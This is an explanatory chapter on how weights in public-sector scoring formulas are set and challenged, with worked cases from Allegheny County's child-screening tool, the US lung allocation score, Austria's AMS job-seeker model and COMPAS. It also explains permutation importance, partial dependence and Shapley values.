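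For the second version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, used a method called LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This left 126 features. The developers also dropped the model that predicted further reports, partly because it over-represented Black children and partly because high scores could simply reflect a custody dispute. They removed public-benefit records because the format had changed and no longer matched the older data. The report lists every feature, but the weights are available only on request.

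Gerchick and colleagues obtained the weights and the data from the county and analysed a slightly updated version in *The Devil is in the Details*, published in 2023 with the American Civil Liberties Union. They argue that such design choices amount to policy decisions made without public debate. For example, a change of file format determined whether differences in benefits records could affect a family's score. Of the households in the data with at least one Black member, 97% had a record of eligibility for public benefits, compared with 80% of other households.

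Another choice was how to combine scores within a household. The model scores each child, but staff see only the highest score in the household or a label based on it. Under the rule the researchers examined, a household is "high risk" if any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. About 15% of children score that high. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of at least one such score. Siblings' scores are related, so the real increase is smaller, but an extra child never lowers the chance. The rule labelled 33% of Black households high risk and 20% of others. Household size did not explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

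The researchers also examined what certain features contributed. A flag for whether anyone had ever been on juvenile probation applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of others, and a family can never remove it. When they retrained the model without the probation data, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was removed from home than to one who was not.) Removing all the "ever in" flags had the same small effect. Among people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioural-health services, that flag added between zero and three points. Three points would take a child from 15 to the high-risk score of 18. Families who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in these records.

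The ACLU team asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none when the paper came out. According to Ho and Burke, the county had earlier told the Associated Press that disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. The developers replied that their work is transparent because they publish the fields and methods for each tool, ABC 17 News reports.

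The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gave a fuller defence in a review of research on the tool's effects, which did not mention the ACLU analysis. Its main evidence was *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to develop the tool. The three researchers compared reports from before and after its introduction, using reports that the tool did not affect as a control. For the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

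Both sets of findings could well be true, because the county compares staff who have the tool with staff who don't, while the ACLU team compares the tool with other versions of itself. Supervisors also overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations in an early study. A smaller gap than before is a strong reason not to return to unaided judgement, but it doesn't justify the probation weight, since a version without that weight might have narrowed the gap further with almost no loss of accuracy.

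### Percentages agreed by consultation: the US lung score

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked patients waiting for a lung by a score whose weights add up to 100%. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national transplant system, sets the policy. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the original weights in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, along with those introduced by an emergency change that the network's board approved in November 2025.

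| Component | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list (urgency) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology: blood type, antibodies and height, which limit suitable donors | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access: under 18, or a previous living donor | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency: distance and travel | 10% | 15% |

Some of the original weights came from "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from people's choices instead of asking them to name percentages. Suppose patient A scores 80 out of 100 for urgency and 40 for efficiency, patient B scores 60 and 80, and they are otherwise equal. Someone who puts A first values 20 points of urgency more than 40 points of efficiency, so urgency must have more than twice the weight of efficiency. If A's efficiency falls to 20 and the same person now prefers B, urgency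 must have less than three times the weight, and further choices narrow the range.

Several rounds of this analysis produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for access, according to Valapour. Before settling the weights for urgency, survival and efficiency, the network's lung committee wanted more modelling of how different values would affect patients. The network then put the package out for public comment in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a proposal prepared by Miller with a separate section on the relative weights. The score in use gave access 25%, not the 20% from the analysis, with 20% for patients under 18 and 5% for previous donors. The difference may be only a matter of labelling, but the committee's records should explain it.

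Agreed weights are often applied to scores that have their own estimated weights, so the reviewer has to trace both. The 25% for urgency is a judgement about values, but the urgency score comes from a statistical model that predicts how long each patient would survive without a transplant.

The emergency change followed an HRSA analysis that found more lungs had gone to patients out of the official order since the new score began. The board raised the efficiency weight to 15% to reduce travel and make the order easier to follow. To make room, it multiplied every other weight by 85/90, which kept their ratios to one another but cut the ratio of urgency to efficiency from 2.5 to about 1.6. In the first invented choice, A led B by 24 points to 23 under the original weights. With the same ratings, B now leads by 26.2 to 24.9, which contradicts the preference for A used to infer the original weights.

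The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* objects that the board acted without prior public comment and against the unanimous view of its lung committee. Two doctors who run a transplant programme in Florida told HRSA that older patients with scarred lungs would lose out, because they may depend on organs from further away. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, pointed to the successive changes in the points for blood type. Transplant rates for patients with type O fell after the 2023 launch, and the network raised their points to 5 that September. The 2025 change cut those points to 4.72. Sinha wrote that nobody had published an analysis of the combined effect. The new weights stayed in force while HRSA collected comments in May 2026.

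The critics have some evidence that the earlier weights worked. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, found higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list after the 2023 score took effect. This supports the system as a whole but cannot show that 10% was the right weight for efficiency.

### What a reviewer can challenge

Assigned weights are the easiest to challenge, because the institution has to give a reason for them and often has none. The reviewer could criticise DUO's points for vocational students without building a rival model, because the agency could not show a link between vocational study and misuse. A hand-set weight may still be right, so the fair request is to test it on random cases and suspend it if it affects groups unequally.

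An institution will usually defend an estimated weight by pointing to the model's accuracy. The reviewer can question the target, the past cases and the rule for keeping features, but the most persuasive challenge is a model that predicts almost as well without the disputed feature. Building one requires data and the ability to retrain, which the ACLU team had and most outsiders lack. If accuracy falls noticeably, somebody must decide whether a smaller gap between groups is worth the loss, and the developers have no special authority to decide that.

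When a weight was set by agreement, the reviewer can challenge the process by asking who was missing from the consultation, whether the numbers match the participants' answers, and whether later changes went through the same steps. Data can reveal consequences that the participants did not foresee, as with blood type O, and give them reason to reconsider the weights, but cannot prove that urgency deserves 25% instead of 23.6%.

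When nobody knows where a weight came from, the reviewer should treat it as an assigned weight without evidence, even if it has been in use for years. The institution should then re-estimate it, justify it or drop it.

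## Reading a scoring formula: the Austrian job-seeker model

Once reviewers know where the weights came from, they can then work out how the weights affect people. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), had a formula that is good to practise on. Its constant and 22 weights are all public, so anyone can check the results with a calculator.

### Two targets and three groups

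In 2015 the agency began planning a system, later called AMAS, to predict each unemployed person's chance of finding work. Unemployment had risen sharply after the 2009 financial crisis, and the agency's budget was limited. The agency believed that expensive support did too little for people with poor prospects and that people with good prospects didn't need it, according to *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Austrian research institute WIFO. The agency therefore planned to concentrate training and job subsidies on those in between.

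Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, who developed the model at the Vienna firm Synthesis Forschung, set out its method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). They define two targets. The short-term target is at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term target is at least 180 days within 24 months. Each person gets a score for each target.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
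|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term score above 66% | Limited, since the agency expects these people to find work themselves |
| Middle | Everyone else | Almost everything, including training and hiring subsidies |
| Low | Long-term score below 25% | Mainly cheaper counselling from outside providers |

A few fixed rules override the scores. Anyone with a firm job offer goes into the high group, anyone under 18 goes into the middle group, and people aged 18 to 24 can't be placed in the low group. Caseworkers could also move people between groups.

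The three groups make the weights harder to interpret than those of the invented lender, where a higher score was always better for the applicant. An Austrian job seeker who wants a training course does best with a score in the middle range.

### From weights to a percentage

The published formula predicts the short-term target at the start of a period of unemployment, which the agency calls a case. It is a logistic regression, so it adds up the weights on the log-odds scale and then converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

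*z* = 0.10 + the weight of every feature that applies to the person

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where e is about 2.718

If no feature applies, *z* is 0.10 and *p* is 1/(1 + 0.905), or 52%. This is the score of the base person, an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling and works in services. He has no care duties or health impairment and lives in a district with a favourable labour market. He worked for at least 1,028 days in the four years before his case and had no earlier case in that time.

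The table gives the main weights. The last column shows the score of someone who differs from the base person only in the named feature.

| Feature | Weight | Odds multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 | 0.87 | 49% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 1.17 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 0.95 | 51% |
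| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 | 1.32 | 59% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 0.51 | 36% |
| Care duties (counted for women only) | −0.15 | 0.86 | 45%, for a woman |
| Fewer than 1,028 days in work | −0.74 | 0.48 | 35% |
| A case in one of the past four years | +0.65 | 1.92 | 68% |
| Cases in two of them | +1.19 | 3.29 | 78% |
| Cases in three or four of them | +1.98 | 7.24 | 89% |

A weight always multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor, but its effect on the percentage varies. Being female lowers the base person's score by 3.5 percentage points, but lowers the score of someone with cases in three or four of the past four years by only 1.5 points, because that score is already close to 100%.

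The 66% threshold is easiest to compare with the weights when converted to log-odds, which gives ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66. A man with one earlier case has a total of 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75 and scores 68%, so he goes into the high group and gets little support. A woman with the same record has a total of 0.61 and scores 65%, so she stays in the middle group and can get a training course. The negative weight on being female, which alarmed many critics, helps her here.

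The same weight would harm women at the other threshold, 25%, where the log-odds are −1.10. The developers did not publish the long-term weights in their 2018 document, so this example assumes the weight on being female is again −0.14. A man with a total of −1.00 would score 27% and stay in the middle group, while an otherwise identical woman would score 24% and drop into the low group.

Which effect matters more depends on how many people are near each threshold. Holl and colleagues report that, among new cases with complete employment records, 39% of men and 21% of women scored in the high range, and 3% of men and 5% of women scored in the low range. That leaves 58% of men and 74% of women in the middle range, which gets the most support. The low range grows as unemployment goes on, to 45% of all cases with complete records after a year and 65% after two years. Holl and colleagues do not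 split these later figures by sex, so we cannot tell whether women remain more likely than men to be in the middle range.

### What each weight is compared with

Every weight in the table is a comparison with a reference category, the option that the developers left out of the formula. The reference category for age is under 30. If the developers had chosen 50 or over instead, the constant would be −0.60, the weight on being under 30 would be +0.70, and the weight on being 30 to 49 would be +0.57, but every score would be the same. Depending on the reference category, a reader might therefore think the formula rewards youth or penalises age.

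The choice of reference category can also hide a large disadvantage. People who finished upper secondary school or university have a weight of just +0.01 relative to people with only compulsory schooling. Compared with people who completed an apprenticeship, however, they have a disadvantage of 0.27, about twice the disadvantage of being female.

The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. All the features here are yes-or-no categories, so each weight describes a complete switch from one category to another. If the formula used age in years, the age weight would apply to a single year and would look tiny beside the others. The drawback of broad categories is that a trivial change can have a large effect. A man of 49 with one earlier case, who otherwise matches the base person, scores 65%, but his score falls to 51% when he turns 50.

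### Features that go together

Previous unemployment can raise a person's score, which seems odd. The weight of +0.65 is for a person who has had one short case, relative to a person who has had none, when both have spent most of the past four years in work. Seasonal work is a likely explanation for the even larger weight of +1.98. Someone who loses a hotel job every autumn and gets it back every winter has many cases but also a good chance of working 90 days in the next seven months.

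An earlier case often comes with other features that affect the score. If the case lasted at least 180 days, the formula subtracts 0.80, and if it included a training course, the formula subtracts another 0.21. A man whose earlier case had both features has a total of −0.26 and scores 44%, less than the base person. If he also worked for fewer than 1,028 days, he scores 27%. A reviewer should therefore calculate scores for realistic combinations of features as well as for single changes.

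Weights also depend on which other features the formula includes. The weight of −0.14 applies to all women, and those with care duties lose another 0.15. If 30% of women had care duties and the developers dropped that feature, the weight on being female would probably move to about −0.19, even with no change in the labour market, because it would include the average effect of care duties. A developer can often shrink the weight on a protected attribute by adding a proxy feature that captures part of its effect.

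A weight also does not show what would happen if somebody changed the feature. Eppel and colleagues compared people who received training or a subsidised job through the agency with similar people who did not, and found that both kinds of support led to more unsubsidised work on average. The model still gives negative weights to a past training course (−0.21) and a past subsidised job (−0.43), probably because caseworkers gave support to people who were already struggling.

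### When a weight differs between people

In the published formula, being female has the same effect on the log-odds at every age and in every occupation. The developers also estimated a 371-term version that drops this assumption. Many of its terms are interactions, which apply only when a person has two or more features together.

In this version, being female adds 0.15 for people under 30 who otherwise match the base person, makes almost no difference for those aged 30 to 49, and subtracts 0.13 for those aged 50 or over. Women in production jobs lose a further 0.43. The single weight of −0.14 is a kind of average over these cases, and it has the wrong sign for some women.

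The longer version also changes the earlier comparison between a man and a woman with one previous case. He now scores 58% and she scores 60%, so both are in the middle group and can get support. The short formula is still useful for learning the arithmetic, but it works badly for these two people, so its scores for them would be a poor basis for a finding of discrimination.

### Splitting a gap between groups

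A reviewer often wants to know how much of the difference between two groups comes from each feature. For a formula without interaction terms, there is an exact answer on the log-odds scale. The average total for women is the constant plus each weight multiplied by the average value of its feature among women. The same is true for men. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

average gap in log-odds = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (average of feature *j* among women − average of feature *j* among men)

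For a yes-or-no feature, the average is the share of people who have it. The next table combines real weights from the Austrian formula with invented shares, on the assumption that the two groups do not differ in any other way.

| Feature | Weight | Women | Men | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 | 100% | 0% | −0.140 |
| Care duties | −0.15 | 30% | 0% | −0.045 |
| Production job (instead of services) | +0.17 | 10% | 60% | −0.085 |
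| Health impairment | −0.67 | 10% | 20% | +0.067 |
| Cases in three or four of the past four years (instead of none) | +1.98 | 20% | 30% | −0.198 |
| Total | | | | −0.401 |

The largest part of this gap comes from repeated unemployment, although the formula treats men and women with the same record alike on that feature. The weight on being female accounts for about a third. If the agency set that weight to zero and changed nothing else, the gap would fall from 0.40 to 0.26. If it retrained the model without the sex feature, the gap would probably fall by less, because other features would act as proxies for sex.

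For a feature with several categories, such as age, the reviewer should add up the contributions of all the categories, because each category's contribution depends on which one is chosen as the reference, but the sum does not.

The split is exact only for average log-odds. Suppose every man has a total of 0.6, while half the women have 0.2 and the other half 1.0. The gap between the averages is zero, yet half the women and none of the men are above the 66% threshold. To explain a gap in who gets support, the reviewer also has to count the people on each side of the threshold.

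The split also does not show whether a contribution is fair. The agency may still have a duty to reduce a gap that arises from health impairments.

### The system behind the formula

The short formula covered only one of 96 models. The developers built a separate model for each combination of two targets, 12 stages of unemployment from the first day to four years or more, and four populations. The populations were people with complete employment records, young people entering work, recent migrants, and everyone else with gaps in their records.

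The agency was reluctant to publish the rest. In a letter to a digital-rights group, AMS (2019) estimated that documenting the other models in the same way would cost about €4,500. The group had also asked for the source code, and the agency replied that the group could get it directly because the developers used open-source programs such as the statistics package R. R's source code is public, but it does not include the code the developers wrote in R.

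A more basic problem is that the agency scored people by sorting them into cells, not by using a regression. Each cell contained everyone with the same combination of features. If 25 of the 50 past job seekers in a cell had met the target, everyone now in that cell scored 50%. Holl and colleagues had described a regression in 2018, and *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) treated it as the core of the system. Eppel and colleagues, drawing on later documentation, explain that the developers used regressions only to illustrate each feature's influence.

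The model had 81,000 possible cells, rather than the 108,000 that multiplying out the categories gives, because it had no category for men with care duties. About 49,000 cells had no past cases. When a cell had fewer than ten cases, the developers dropped features one by one until it was large enough.

This method allows for every possible interaction, but its scores are unstable in small cells. If six of the ten past job seekers in a cell found enough work, everyone now in that cell scores 60% and can get support. If a seventh had found enough work, the current job seekers would all score 70% and lose most of that support.

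A system like this has no single weight for being female. A reviewer with access to the cells could compare each women's cell with the matching men's cell and average the differences, weighting each by the number of people in the pair.

### The young-adult model

In another of the formulas, which later became public, the weight on being female has the opposite sign. For people under 25 it is +0.20, and the weight on care duties, again counted only for women, is −1.05. A young woman without children is therefore more likely than a similar young man to be placed in the high group, where she gets less support, while a young mother is much less likely to be placed there.

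In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025), Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues tested this formula on 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. They linked survey answers to employment records, which showed who later met the short-term target. They kept 30% of the sample, about 200 people, for the test and used the rest to train models for comparison.

The formula correctly predicted the outcome for 67% of the people in the test. That is a poor result, because only about a third of the sample met the target, so predicting failure for everyone would have done about as well. Only 50% of the people it placed in the high group met the target, compared with the 73% reported for young adults in the agency's documentation.

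Women did somewhat better than men in the labour market, and the formula exaggerated the difference. The share who met the target was 9 percentage points higher among women, while the share whom the formula placed in the high group was 19 points higher. Among people who did not find enough work, women were also 19 points more likely than men to be in the high group. These are the most harmful mistakes for job seekers, because someone who needs help does not get it. (Achterhold and colleagues call them false positives, since a "positive" prediction here means finding work.)

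The test sample is small for such precise conclusions. The reported rates imply that the formula put only about 20 people in the high group, nearly all of them women. If 10 of 20 met the target, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 70%, so the documented 73% is just outside it. The sample also covers only one city and one year, and some people may have found work because caseworkers had supported them. The audit is reasonable evidence that the formula favoured young men in allocating support, but weak evidence of how much.

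A new model, a logistic regression fitted to the Vienna data, classified 69% of the people correctly but widened the gap in predictions to 30 points. Achterhold and colleagues narrowed the gap with several correction methods.

### Checking the logarithms

For their audit, Achterhold and colleagues had to convert published odds ratios into weights. An odds ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds, and its natural logarithm is the feature's weight in a logistic regression. But a note under their table of weights gives the conversion as log10, the logarithm to base 10, a discrepancy that readers should check.

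If the note is correct, all the weights are too small by a factor of 2.303, the ratio of a natural logarithm to a base-10 one. Correcting them would multiply every total by that factor. People would stay in the same order, so the AUC of 0.65, which depends only on ranking, would not change. But scores would move away from 50%, which would change who passes the threshold.

One example is a woman who is 22 at the start of her case, went to vocational school and lives in the district type with the lowest weight. With the weights as printed, her total is 0.43 and she scores 61%. Multiplying that total by 2.303 gives 0.99 and a score of 73%, which moves her from the middle group to the high group. An otherwise identical man would score 56% or 63% and stay in the middle group either way. The accuracy, precision and gender gaps reported in the audit could therefore all be wrong.

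More probably, the note is wrong and the weights are right. The weight on vocational school is 1.10, which gives an odds ratio of 3.0 if it is a natural logarithm and 12.6 if it is a base-10 logarithm. The higher figure is hard to believe because the main formula gives 1.32 for the same kind of schooling. Every weight in the table also matches the natural logarithm of an odds ratio with two decimal places. The weight of −0.71 for one type of district does not match the base-10 logarithm of any such ratio, since 0.19 gives −0.72 and 0.20 gives −0.70. This second argument assumes that the agency published its odds ratios to two decimal places. Checking the original documentation could settle the question.

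### Who fell into each group

Eppel and colleagues studied the broader question of whether the three groups were a sensible way to allocate support. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian Trade Union Federation, which both represent workers, commissioned the study. For data-protection reasons, the researchers could not use the real scores, so they reconstructed the system for people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They used regressions instead of cells and changed the thresholds from 66% to 55% and from 25% to 30% to make the groups about the right size.

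On average, 13.3% of unemployed people fell into the high group, 58.8% into the middle group and 27.8% into the low group. The low group is much larger than in the developers' figures for new cases, mainly because this count includes people who had been out of work for a long time.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days unemployed in the past five years | 290 | 433 | 989 |
| Average days employed in the past five years | 1,291 | 855 | 472 |

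Many people in the low group were older, had health problems or had few qualifications. The middle group had the highest share of women, which fits the pattern in the developers' own figures, and the highest share of people under 25.

The researchers then estimated the effect of support in the low and middle groups. Hiring subsidies and jobs in non-profit projects clearly helped the low group more. Training courses added more days of work in the middle group, but the increase was larger in the low group relative to the days its members would have worked without training. Subsidies for course fees had a similar effect in both groups.

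So the agency's plan would have taken some of its most effective support away from the people who benefited most from it. The scores may have accurately predicted who would find work, but the agency needed to know who would benefit from help. The hospital example had the same kind of mismatch between target and purpose.

### Does accuracy justify the weights?

In its letter, the agency, AMS, acknowledged that real prejudices in the labour market also appear in the scores, and argued that excluding them would distort the results. It gave the example of a 52-year-old man with a degree who loses his job after an illness and can no longer work in his profession. AMS said that if the system left out his age and health, it would rate his chances as excellent, and he would feel that nobody was taking him seriously.

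AMS added that it had other programmes to counter disadvantage. The social affairs ministry's leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019) likewise says that AMS must continue to reduce labour-market inequality through training, subsidies and advice to employers.

Allhutter and colleagues point out that the developers chose which parts of reality to include, and they reject the claim that the system simply captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The law allows the agency to collect data on how employers recruit, but the system used only data on job seekers and their regions, so it treated unemployment mainly as a result of personal characteristics. It also counted care duties only for women. The head of the agency defended this by saying that care duties had very little effect on men's job prospects.

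They also warn of a feedback loop. Suppose 24% of the people in a cell meet the long-term target, and a fifth of those do so only because of a training course. The cell falls into the low group and its members lose the course. After the agency's next annual data update, the cell's score is about 19%, which appears to confirm the original decision. Caseworkers could interrupt the loop by moving people into the middle group. The agency also cited a policy of equal funding for men and women as a safeguard, but according to Allhutter and colleagues, that policy had since ended.

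The agency's argument is convincing about the prediction. Without the weights on age and health, the 52-year-old might well have been placed in the high group and received little help. But the agency still has to decide how an accurate prediction should be used. Eppel and colleagues note that most other countries use such scores to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them sooner. Used that way, the same weights would direct more support to people who face discrimination, whereas the Austrian plan would give less support to a person whose score fell far enough.

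AMS took more care over the 66% threshold. It explained that predictions were least reliable near 50%, so it set both thresholds well away from that point to put uncertain cases in the middle group. By the earlier formula for comparing errors, a 66% threshold treats wrongly withholding support as about 1.9 times as bad as giving it needlessly. However, Allhutter and colleagues found that AMS's explanation contradicts the 2018 document, which they read as saying that the developers chose the thresholds to maximise the combined rate of correct predictions.

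### The ban and the court rulings

The agency planned to introduce the system throughout Austria in January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it, ruling that it lacked a sufficient legal basis and amounted to prohibited profiling. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the agency that December, but the authority appealed to a higher court, which ordered a new review.

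On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the agency. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that human oversight was decisive. Caseworkers could use other information and override the score, so the court found that the system did not make prohibited automated decisions. The case was about data protection, so the ruling does not establish that the weights or the three groups were fair. The ruling also relies on caseworkers being willing to disagree with the score, and the doctors in the American hospital study rarely did so with much effect.

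By then the system no longer existed. The ban had covered stored data as well as use, and in autumn 2020 the agency had to delete everything it had developed, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. Johannes Kopf, the head of the agency, put the loss at about €2.5 million and said the agency would not revive the project. He added that if the project started again today, it would probably use AI instead of regression. Because of the deletion, nobody can now re-score past cases to check how closely any of the published formulas matched the scores caseworkers saw.

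## Measuring feature influence in complex models

The cells behind the Austrian scores had no single weight for being female, and the complex models that many institutions now use also lack a single weight for each feature. Some are tree ensembles, such as the random forests in the tax study. Others are neural networks, which pass the inputs through several layers of arithmetic. These layers contain many weights, but none describes a feature's overall effect.

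Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a model of this kind. The model has only two yes-or-no features, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | No permanent job | Permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clean record | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A clean record adds 0.1 to the score of someone without a permanent job and 0.3 to the score of someone with one, so it has no single weight. Reviewers instead use permutation importance, partial dependence and Shapley values. In the examples below, the lender's records contain 100 past borrowers in each of the four boxes, and each box's score is the share of its borrowers who repaid.

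### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions worsen when one feature's values are randomly shuffled. The reviewer measures the model's average error on past borrowers, then shuffles that feature's values among them and leaves the rest of their data unchanged. The reviewer then runs the model again, without retraining it, and compares the two errors.

The average squared error of the lender's model is 0.205. Shuffling the payment records raises it to 0.230, and shuffling the job entries raises it to 0.255. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the error after shuffling by the error before and calls the result "model reliance". A value of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. The lender's model has a reliance of 1.12 on payment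 records and 1.24 on job entries.

Shuffling a feature's values and measuring the change in error shows how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature, but not whether the feature helps or harms anyone. It can also miss a severe effect on a small group. If a model rejects the 1% of applicants who have a foreign credit record, shuffling that feature will hardly change the overall error. Reviewers can partly solve this by measuring the change in each group's approval rate instead.

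A biased target distorts the measure too. In the hospital example, last year's costs would look essential, even though they made the model worse at finding the sickest patients.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how a model's average score changes as one feature changes. The reviewer sets every past borrower's record to show no missed payments, leaves their other entries unchanged, scores them all and averages the scores. The reviewer then repeats this with every record showing a missed payment. For a feature such as income, the reviewer does this at many values and plots the averages as a curve.

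With a missed payment, half the lender's borrowers score 0.2 and half score 0.4, an average of 0.3. With a clean record, the average is 0.5. The partial dependence is the difference, 0.2, which is halfway between the effects for people with and without a permanent job.

An average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. In the longer Austrian formula, being female raised the total for people under 30 and lowered it by a similar amount for people aged 50 or over. With equal numbers in the two age groups, a partial dependence plot would show almost no effect of sex. A reviewer should draw a separate curve for each group, or a line for each person.

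The method can also create records of people who could not exist. If the reviewer sets everyone's time at their current address to 30 years, the sample will include 22-year-olds who have lived there for 30 years. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's scores for them mean little, yet those scores count towards the average.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide one person's score among the features. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the idea to predictions.

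In a hypothetical model, the output is 0.2 for an applicant with neither a clean record nor a permanent job, 0.3 with only a clean record, 0.4 with only a permanent job, and 0.7 with both. An applicant with both features scores 0.5 more than one with neither, but how much of that difference is attributed to each feature depends on which is added first.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
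| A first, then B | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.5. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. For *n* features, the value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *j*) − v(S) ]

where S is any set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *j*. Twenty features have about a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

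Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in unknown features. In the example, an absent feature meant a missed payment or no permanent job, so the baseline was the weakest possible applicant. SHAP usually fills in unknown features with values from a sample of real people. If that sample is the lender's 400 past borrowers, the baseline is their average score, 0.4. The same applicant then gets 0.125 for the clean record and 0.175 for the job, which add up to 0.3. Both answers are correct, but the first explains why she scores higher than the weakest applicant, and the second why she scores above average. A report that gives Shapley values is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

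For an additive formula like the lender's original one, a feature's Shapley value against an average baseline is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. An applicant who earns £500 a month more than average gets 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for income.

### Attributing a gap between two groups

Each person's Shapley values add up to the difference between their score and the baseline. Using the same baseline for everyone, a reviewer can average each feature's Shapley values within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's. These differences add up exactly to the gap between the groups' average scores, because the baseline cancels out.

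Suppose men and women apply to the lender in these proportions. The Shapley values use the weakest applicant as the baseline.

| | Score | Value of record | Value of job | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Clean record only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Permanent job only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | 30% |

Men score 0.51 on average and women 0.41. A clean record has an average value of 0.12 for men and 0.10 for women, and a permanent job has one of 0.19 for men and 0.11 for women. So 0.02 of the 0.10 gap comes from payment records and 0.08 from jobs.

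The same share of women and men, 70%, have a clean payment record. The 0.02 attributed to payment records arises because the model gives less credit for a clean record to people without permanent jobs, and more women than men lack permanent jobs. It does not show that women have worse payment records. A reviewer should compare how common a feature is in each group before explaining its share of the gap.

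The split also changes if the reviewer studies decisions instead of scores. If the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6, only applicants with both features get a loan, who make up 50% of men and 30% of women. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the Shapley calculation gives each feature half of the credit for every approval. Payment records therefore account for half of the approval gap, but only a fifth of the score gap.

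### Age, race and the COMPAS score

All of these calculations require the reviewer to be able to run the model. COMPAS produces risk scores that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, including one for reoffending in general and another for violent reoffending. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells COMPAS and keeps the formula secret, so outside researchers had to infer the influence of each feature from past scores.

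The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender. Researchers later used the same data to study what drives the scores.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) measured how much of the variation in the violence score different factors explained across 4,020 defendants. Age alone explained 57%, criminal history alone about 20%, and gender and race together 10%. Adding age to a model that already included all the other factors explained a further 48% of the variation, while no other factor added more than 5%. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds.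 Age mattered less in the general score, where it explained 27% on its own.

Stevenson and Slobogin were concerned about sentencing, where judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who sees only "high risk of violence" may take it as a sign of bad character, when the main reason for the label is that the defendant is 19. COMPAS isn't unusual in giving age so much weight. In eight risk tools with public formulas, Stevenson and Slobogin found that age counted at least as much as the measure of criminal history they compared it with.

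*Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* describes roughly 60% of the score as "attributable to age" in its abstract. This wording is easy to misread, because the figure is a share of the variation in scores between defendants, not of any one defendant's score. If every defendant were 30, age would explain none of the variation, even with the same formula.

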